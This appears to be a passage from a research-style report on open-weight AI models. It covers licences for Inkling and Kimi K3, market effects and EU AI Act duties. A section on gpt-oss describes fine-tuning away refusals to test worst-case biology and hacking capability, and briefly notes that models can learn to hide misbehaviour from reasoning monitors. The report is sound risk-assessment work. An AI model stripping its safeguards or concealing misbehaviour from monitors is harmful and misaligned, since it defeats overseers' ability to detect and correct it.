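| Selling access to the model | Free | Free | Separate agreement if the corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months |
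| Displaying the model's name | Not required | Not required | Required above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

The hosting rule applies to companies that sell "Model as a Service", which means giving customers direct access to a language model or to fine-tuning. It does not cover a finished product with a model inside it, or a service that only forwards requests to another host. The $20 million threshold applies to all revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

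Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for describing K3 as "open weight" and never as "open source". A commenter on Hugging Face thought even "open weights" was too generous for a model with such a rule. But anyone can still download and run K3, and the licence does not ban using its outputs to train a competitor.

### A cloud company with $100 million in revenue

Suppose a cloud company with $100 million in yearly revenue and no agreement with Moonshot wants to host both models, fine-tune them and resell the results.

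| Plan | Inkling | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model internally | Free | Free |
| Sell access to the original or a fine-tuned version | Free | Agreement needed first |
| Sell copies of a fine-tuned version | Free, with the licence and notices | Agreement needed first |
| Choose a product name | Own name, with credit to Inkling as the origin | Own name, with no duty to display "Kimi K3" |

For Inkling, the main difficulties are technical. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill almost 2 terabytes of chip memory. The company would also have to decide what to do about the acceptable use policy, which makes it responsible for its customers' compliance. A customer who used Inkling to reject job applicants automatically would break that policy without breaking Apache 2.0. Some hosts add their own terms. Nvidia (2026) offers Inkling under its own model agreement and trial terms, and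 lists Apache 2.0 as additional information.

Under K3's licence, it doesn't matter if hosting brings in only $1 million of the company's $100 million in annual revenue, and moving the hosting business into a subsidiary would not help. With average monthly revenue of $8.3 million, the company is exempt from the branding rule unless the product has more than 100 million monthly users. The licence sets no price for the agreement, so the company cannot work out its costs before it negotiates.

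The hosting rule also requires a company that sells access to any language model to sign an agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. If the cloud company hosts Inkling, it needs Moonshot's permission to sell a legal research tool built on K3, while a company of the same size that hosts no models does not. Internal use is exempt only if no one outside the company receives the outputs, so a report that K3 wrote for a client would probably not qualify. The cloud company could avoid these requirements by buying access to K3 from Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

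### Whether anyone owns the weights

These conditions assume that Moonshot has rights in the weights, which is doubtful. Copyright protects creative expression, and a model's weights are numbers that a computer calculated. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* explains that US law excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from copyright, and that the Copyright Office extends this to formulas and algorithms. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data".

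Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and design, but it would have to show that the weights, which no person wrote, reflect those choices. Other countries may decide differently. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that weights are protected in the EU by database right, which is separate from copyright.

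Doubt about whether copyright covers model weights hurts Moonshot more than Inkling's users. If it doesn't, people don't need a copyright licence to use Inkling, and the patent clause in Apache 2.0 can still protect them. But Moonshot could not then sue a host for copyright infringement and would have to argue that the host had agreed to a contract. Henderson and Lemley think courts may find that copyright law overrides such contracts. They knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an order to enforce its model terms, although some had suspended accounts.

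Hosts have practical reasons to comply anyway. They may want Moonshot's technical help or early access to its next model, and few would want to be the test case. Interconnected reports that US companies are already signing agreements for K3.

The Linux Foundation tried to remove the uncertainty in May 2026 with OpenMDW 1.1, the licence that Vultr lists for Trinity Large's reasoning version. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so a user has permission whichever of them turns out to apply. But it also ends the rights of anyone who sues over copyright in the model, so a novelist who sued the developer for training on her books would have to stop using the model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0.

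### Why Apache 2.0 does not make a model open source

For ordinary software, an Apache licence on the source code is enough to make a program open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, set a higher bar for AI in 2024. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission, and the developer must provide:

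- the parameters, on approved terms;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that people need a work in the form a programmer would normally change, and that weights alone are not that form. Someone with only the weights can fine-tune the model but cannot remove a faulty source from the training data and retrain.

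Apache 2.0 applies to whatever a developer publishes under it and does not require the developer to publish more. Inkling does not meet the definition of open-source AI because Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed too little about the training data for anyone to rebuild the model. K3 fails for the same reason and because large hosts must ask permission. A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source software in organisations, lists the commercial models Mixtral and Granite among those that do not meet the definition, although their developers have released versions under Apache 2.0. It lists Ai2's OLMo as one that does.

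Few models meet the definition's requirement for information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that did. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk reached a similar result for 40 models with available weights. Dolan objects that a strict data requirement is impossible to meet, because developers often have no right to share their training data. The definition allows for this by accepting a detailed description of data that a developer cannot share. The definition has no legal force, and the EU's AI Act has its own exemption for open models.

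### Why companies give models away

Moonshot began with a closed model. According to Interconnected, the first Kimi attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones. Programmers in the United States then discovered Kimi through its coding ability, and K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. Such attention can bring customers and investors. It may also help with hiring, since engineers can study a company's work before they apply, though that effect is hard to measure from outside.

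Moonshot also lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. Other hosts can serve the rest, as well as customers who refuse to send data to a Chinese company. Through the hosting rule, Moonshot is trying to earn some of that revenue, all of which the hosts would keep under an MIT or Apache licence.

In its announcement of Inkling, reposted by traeai, Thinking Machines concedes that the model is not the strongest available and presents it as a good base for customisation. The company sells a different product, Tinker, a paid platform on which customers can fine-tune Inkling. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models for a similar reason, since people who run them need chips. Arcee had less other business to rely on when it put much of its capital into the $20 million Trinity project.

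A free model can also put pressure on competitors. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Companies that controlled distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships gained when the software around them became free. Microsoft, for example, first fought Linux, a free operating system, and later sold it as a service on its cloud. A company that earns its money from cloud computing or advertising can afford to give away a model even when models are a competitor's only product.

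Releasing a model openly also benefits competitors. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Moonshot in effect helped train a US model that came out the day before K3.

### Free weights and falling prices

Many people expect open weights to turn models into a commodity, a product that customers choose on price alone. The argument runs as follows:

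1. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model.
2. The hosts compete, so the price falls towards the cost of running the chips.
3. Developers of closed models must then charge less or lose customers.

DeepSeek-R1 fits this argument well. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview, and the MIT licence let other hosts charge even less. K3 fits it badly, as the prices and test costs that Taboga collected show:

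| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of running the Intelligence Index tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | $0.55 | $2.19 | not given |
| o1-preview (closed) | $15.00 | $60.00 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |

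K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole set of tests cost only 29 percent less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, twice the median for all models. Based on the per-task costs that Artificial Analysis published, the saving was only about 10 percent. K3 was also the slowest of the six models from 2026 that Taboga compared.

Competition between hosts did not lower K3's price at first. On the day the weights came out, seven companies offered the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many hosts. Willison noted that most charged the same price as Moonshot. Their agreements with Moonshot may have left them little room to undercut it, or a model with 1.56 terabytes of weights may be expensive to run. Prices from a single day are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

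DeepSeek also raised its output prices on 16 August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model. DeepSeek has released its recent models under the MIT licence, so other hosts are free to offer them at lower prices. If they cannot do so at a profit, the old prices were probably below cost.

A permissive licence doesn't guarantee that hosts will want a model, either. Doubleword, a hosting company, stopped offering the compressed version of Inkling on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after its release, and recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead.

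### Usage and revenue

Usage has moved towards open models much more clearly than prices suggest. Taboga estimated the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

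The four companies' share barely changed in the year after R1, then fell sharply within six months. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, but the market grew faster. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Shares of tokens and revenue differ, however, because closed models cost more per token. Taboga cites a mid-2025 study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. At those prices, closed models would have accounted for about 97 percent of the revenue. If the same eightfold price gap held in July 2026, the four companies would have received about 71 percent of the revenue with only 23 percent of the tokens. Their share of revenue would fall below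 half if their prices were less than about 3.3 times those of the rest.

This calculation is rough, because prices have changed since 2025 and the remaining 77 percent includes some closed models from other companies. OpenRouter also attracts customers who switch easily. The calculation leaves out chat assistant subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with developers, both of which probably favour closed models. The claim that closed firms still take most of the revenue is therefore likely true, but their share on OpenRouter has probably fallen a good deal.

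A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData offers a partial explanation. Of the developers surveyed, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 percent of respondents complained that open models performed too poorly, while 27 percent cited the cost of computing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, blames a lack of good tools. Taboga's broader explanation is that customers usually buy a service with software, support and legal guarantees, none of which the weights provide.

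### Products built on open weights

Some companies have built that service around someone else's model. The coding company Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 on top of Kimi K2.5 without crediting Moonshot, according to *AI Model Licensing*, a page on the legal information site Recording Law. The same page reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek-V3 and deleted the MIT licence file, although keeping that file is almost the only thing the licence requires. Such omissions seem to be common, since a study that Yuskeselieva cites found that a model's notice reached the final application in only 5.75 percent of cases.

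These cases support the view that models can become interchangeable. Cursor kept its customers and brand, while most users had no way of knowing whose model they were using. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Under Moonshot's newer licence, the terms for a product like Cursor's would depend on who owns it. A coding tool that uses K3 is not "Model as a Service", so an independent company would only have to display the model's name, and only once the company was large enough. But Cursor now belongs to the same group as xAI, which sells access to its Grok models, so under the affiliate rule it would need an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 in its product.

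### What downloads leave out

Most of this would not show up in download counts. At one point Thinking Machines Lab's model page for Inkling showed four downloads in the previous month and the independent mirror showed 25, although the page already mentioned outside hosts selling access to the model. One download by a host can serve millions of requests. An automated test that downloads the same files every night raises the count without adding any users.

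Download shares are also biased towards small models. Thousands of people can run a 2-billion-parameter model on their own computers, whereas K3 needs a cluster that few organisations have. Compressed copies and mirrors may be listed as separate models, which splits the original's count. A large download share suggests developer interest, but it does not show how much anyone used the model or paid for it.

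### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices offer another test, because investors have money at stake in who gains and who loses. Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around the two releases:

| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX, chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
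| Alphabet, the owner of Google | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors question how many chips AI would need, while K3 showed them that another company could supply a near-frontier model at the existing price. K3 then did the most damage to companies that sold similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses and lost little or nothing.

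The fear that demand for chips would fall was wrong, or at least premature. Cheaper tokens led people to use far more of them, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

The contrast between the two releases is weaker evidence than it looks. Z.ai and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much. Both periods overlapped with earnings season, and the second also included a broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga lists these problems and does not claim that the releases caused the changes. Inkling also came out in the second period, but it is unlikely to explain the 35 percent fall in Z.ai's shares, since it scored below GLM-5.2 on most tests in Thinking Machines' own comparison.

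The two companies that lost the most in July 2026 had both published open weights. Thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0 and 1.8 percent, respectively. If K3 caused even part of the open-weight developers' losses, investors saw a strong open model as a greater danger to other open-weight developers than to the closed companies it was supposed to undercut.

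## gpt-oss: what happens to capabilities and safeguards after release

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion. By releasing the weights, OpenAI gave up the ability to block a customer, add a filter or switch the model off, as it could with a closed model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the released models, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

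If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in gpt-oss, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone could keep using the old one. Withdrawing the licence, even if Apache 2.0 allowed it, would not delete files from people's computers. This permanence also helps honest users, who can rely on a model that its developer cannot change or discontinue.

OpenAI cannot see what people do with gpt-oss on their own machines, because those copies send no data back to OpenAI. People who use gpt-oss through a hosting company are easier to monitor and stop, since the host can keep logs and close accounts.

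The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before the release. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities. Filters outside the model, such as a program that screens its answers, protect people only if whoever runs the model installs them.

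### Trying to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals, then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They did this because they thought developers' usual test of open models, counting how often the released version refused harmful requests, revealed little about an attacker willing to retrain the model.

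The hypothetical attacker has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That last assumption depends more on the attacker lacking expertise than lacking money, because the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million at $2 per hour.

The study measured the results against the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point.

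| Biology test | Expert score | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: explain what went wrong in a published lab procedure | 42% median, 54% for the higher expert baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for procedures that are not online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on hands-on experience | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
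| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |

On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore matches the results of its own tests better than those of the SecureBio tests.

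Fine-tuning the model for hacking barely improved its performance. The model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or managing time poorly, which the training did not fix.

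Repeated attempts could compensate for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple software tools, so a better-equipped team might have made the model more capable.

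### What METR could and could not review

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

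METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI improved the study in response, for example by adding training data on faulty lab procedures and fixing errors in ProtocolQA that had inflated the scores.

METR's main remaining criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. This is a serious gap because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the only exception. Outsiders can use the comparison with o3 to see how gpt-oss ranked, but not to judge how far either model was from High.

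The claim that gpt-oss stayed below High is therefore "asserted". The claim that it was roughly as capable as o3 in biology has better support, because SecureBio's tests also suggest this. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned versions private, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests on them.

METR also notes that the study left out the possibility that a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the resulting model. An attacker would then benefit from the start-up's budget and expertise for free.

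### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's decision also rested on a comparison with models that anyone could already download. The idea is to count only the harm that a release adds:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The difference is small if attackers already have an equally capable model, even when both terms are large. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do.

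They did not fine-tune the open models already in circulation, so the comparison probably understated those models' abilities. That strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little.

Test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of R1 would require nine such chips, and those of Kimi K2 would require thirteen. An attacker with one chip therefore gained more from gpt-oss than the scores reflect. The study lists ease of use among the factors it did not measure.

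The main objection to the argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and the best open model scores 70. Eight releases in a row could each add 4 points, and each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the eighth model would score 102.

OpenAI's study first used R1-0528 as its main comparison. During the study, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI cites these newer models as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if it had been released a few months earlier.

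A developer can argue that withholding its model would not remove Kimi K2 from anyone's computer. This is a good argument for a company whose model is no better than existing ones. It is weaker for the developer with the strongest open model, because other developers can cite that release to justify their own. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. An absolute limit would stop the gradual increase in risk, but outsiders can hold a company to a limit only if they know what it is.

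### How far open models have moved since 2025

The 2025 result was soon outdated. Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, in July 2026. It is far from the strongest open model, but it scores well above gpt-oss-120b in the two companies' own tests. The newer scores come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling-Small |
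|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real code | 62.4% | 80.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 47.8% |

Any differences in how the companies ran the tests are unlikely to explain gaps as large as the last two. None of these tests measures the biology skills that concerned OpenAI, so they do not show whether a later open model has reached High.

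The change in hacking is easier to see. In 2025, every model in OpenAI's study failed the simulated network attacks when given no hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a different, long simulated attack once in ten attempts. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

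### Permission and practical access

Anyone may download these models, but many people lack the hardware to run them. The weights take up this much memory:

Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

OpenAI stores 114.7 billion of gpt-oss-120b's parameters, those in its experts, at 4.25 bits each, which takes 61 gigabytes. If the other 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, the total is 65 gigabytes, which matches the size of the published file. The same calculation gives 14 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b.

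Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights need 816 gigabytes. Meta recommends two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which would leave about 200 gigabytes for the text being processed and other software. Apple had not announced a price for the 512-gigabyte version at the launch. Four machines with 256 gigabytes each would also work and cost roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

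Kimi K3 is larger still. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at exactly 4 bits each, but the published files total 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts need more precision.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | One 80 GB AI chip |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 GB at 8 bits | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
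| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB at 4 bits, 1.56 TB as published | At least twenty 80 GB chips for the published weights alone; Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips |

Most individuals cannot meet these requirements for running K3 privately. An organised group could meet them more easily by renting 64 chips at $2 an hour each, or $128 an hour in total. Fine-tuning a model takes several times as much memory as running it, which means far more people can use K3 than can modify it.

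Smaller models also catch up with older large ones. Epoch AI reported on 15 August 2025, ten days after the gpt-oss release, that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. By September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single GPU 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single server 10 points below. A point gap does not convert directly into months, so these figures neither confirm nor refute Epoch AI's estimate.

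### Who benefits from access

A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to another company. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* lists control over data as a reason businesses choose open weights, but notes that they can require computing power and expertise. OpenAI makes a similar case for health care where privacy and cost limit the alternatives. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic medical conversations. The result is promising, but it does not establish that patients would be better off.

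According to Mozilla, farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal.

Open weights also let independent researchers look inside a model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits such work with showing how shallow refusal training is, which outsiders could hardly have established by querying a closed service. OpenAI avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, because earlier work had found that this can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Researchers can therefore use gpt-oss to study whether reading a model's reasoning helps to catch misbehaviour.

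In cyber defence, the team that won a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks whether text breaks a given policy. But attackers can use the same skills, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that attackers may need less time to study a fix than users need to receive it. Developers of closed models can instead give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did by offering Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. This is safer, but it does little for small organisations that aren't invited.

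gpt-oss is weaker in some neglected languages. On a general knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3 percent but scored only 72.3 percent in Swahili and 62.4 percent in Yoruba. The smaller version scored 50.1 percent in Yoruba. o3 scored 78.0 percent in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker with access to both o3 and gpt-oss would have been better served by o3, the closed model.

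Open weights let speakers of a language improve the model themselves, without waiting for a company to see a market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, for example, has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Such projects still need data and skilled people, and the data may be harder to find than the model for a language with few written texts.

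### Testing before the releases of 2026

Thinking Machines followed much of OpenAI's approach with Inkling. It tested the model internally and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that these versions gave no new help on dangerous tasks beyond what existing open models gave.

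That last test seems narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals, but not a second stage of training to make the model as skilled as possible at biology or hacking. Its post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was. The company does say that matching existing open models is not enough by itself, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

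The company has begun to launch models before releasing their weights. It previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 but, Axios reported, held back the weights for testing. It released them on 30 July. In early November it launched Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. At first, customers could use it only through Tinker, where the company can monitor use and withdraw access. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company as saying it intended to release the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, after outside safety testing.

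The delay gives testers a last chance to stop the release, which is irreversible. Its value depends on whether a bad result would stop the release. Thinking Machines named the release week before the tests were complete, which suggests that it did not expect a bad result.

Meta disclosed less in its launch announcement for Muse Spark Open. It said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model had met the release criteria of Meta's own safety framework. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* also reports Meta's claim of "strong safeguards". Without published results, that claim counts as "asserted". Others can also remove the safety training later.

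Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might last longer. Thinking Machines points to research in which removing documents about weapons lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two findings are compatible because a model can still learn a fact from half the documents. A capable model might also work out some of what developers removed, and an attacker could try to add it back.

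### Evidence of real misuse

Wallace and colleagues cite indirect evidence of misuse, namely OpenAI's reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and attack code. OpenAI can compile these reports because it sees the requests sent to its own services, so they provide little evidence about downloaded models.

Wallace and colleagues also list several published "uncensored" versions of open models, including one of R1 from the search company Perplexity. People do remove safeguards in practice, but these releases are not evidence that anyone used them to cause harm, since some users only want a model that will discuss politics, medicine or computer security without refusing. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox are not evidence of harmful use either, because researchers carried them out as a demonstration.

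Open models are attractive for private work because their use isn't logged, but this also makes misuse hard to count. Someone who receives a phishing message can rarely tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. A low number of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

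## The EU AI Act and the US debate of 2026: what governments can still do

Governments have to decide how to treat open-weight models without a reliable count of how often those models are misused. The European Union chose its approach in 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops the model and makes it available in the EU under its own name. Uploading free weights to a public download site counts as making the model available, even if the company is based in Beijing or San Francisco.

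### What the AI Act waives for open models

The table shows the duties listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers to health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Required |
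| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Waived | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft | Does not apply | Required |

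The waiver is based on the idea that a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and usage instructions are public. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), releasing a model under a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the duties on those two subjects still apply.

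A model with systemic risk loses the whole waiver. Publishing the weights lets people inspect a model but does not make it less dangerous. Some of the extra duties don't suit open weights. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer that must reduce risks throughout a model's life cannot update the copies on other people's computers. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do most of the useful safety work before release.

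The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Providers of older models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or up to €15 million for companies with revenue below €500 million. A recall could remove a model from official download pages and hosts in the EU, but not from private machines.

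### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies for the waiver only if it lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer, or to pass on modified versions under the same terms. It may also contain narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

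- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for specific uses

Apache 2.0 and MIT meet these conditions, but the Kimi K3 licence almost certainly does not. It requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot first, according to the text Willison quotes, and this is in effect a separate commercial licence for a specific use. The Commission also counts a model as monetised if it is free for some users but others must pay above a certain scale, and Moonshot has asked for as much as 30 percent of what the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The companies had not reached an agreement.

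Moonshot therefore owes the EU full documentation and a representative for K3, whatever the model's training compute.

Inkling's Apache licence qualifies on its own, and Tinker, the paid fine-tuning platform, does not change that because customers can use the model without it. It is less certain whether the separate acceptable use policy is allowed. A ban on weapons work fits the safety exception, but Thinking Machines Lab can change the policy at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for objective criteria.

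The EU's test does not require a company to release its training code, so it can get the waiver for a model that the Open Source Initiative would not call open source.

### The line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. A developer must estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

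The Commission accepts two ways of estimating compute. One starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The other starts from the model's design:

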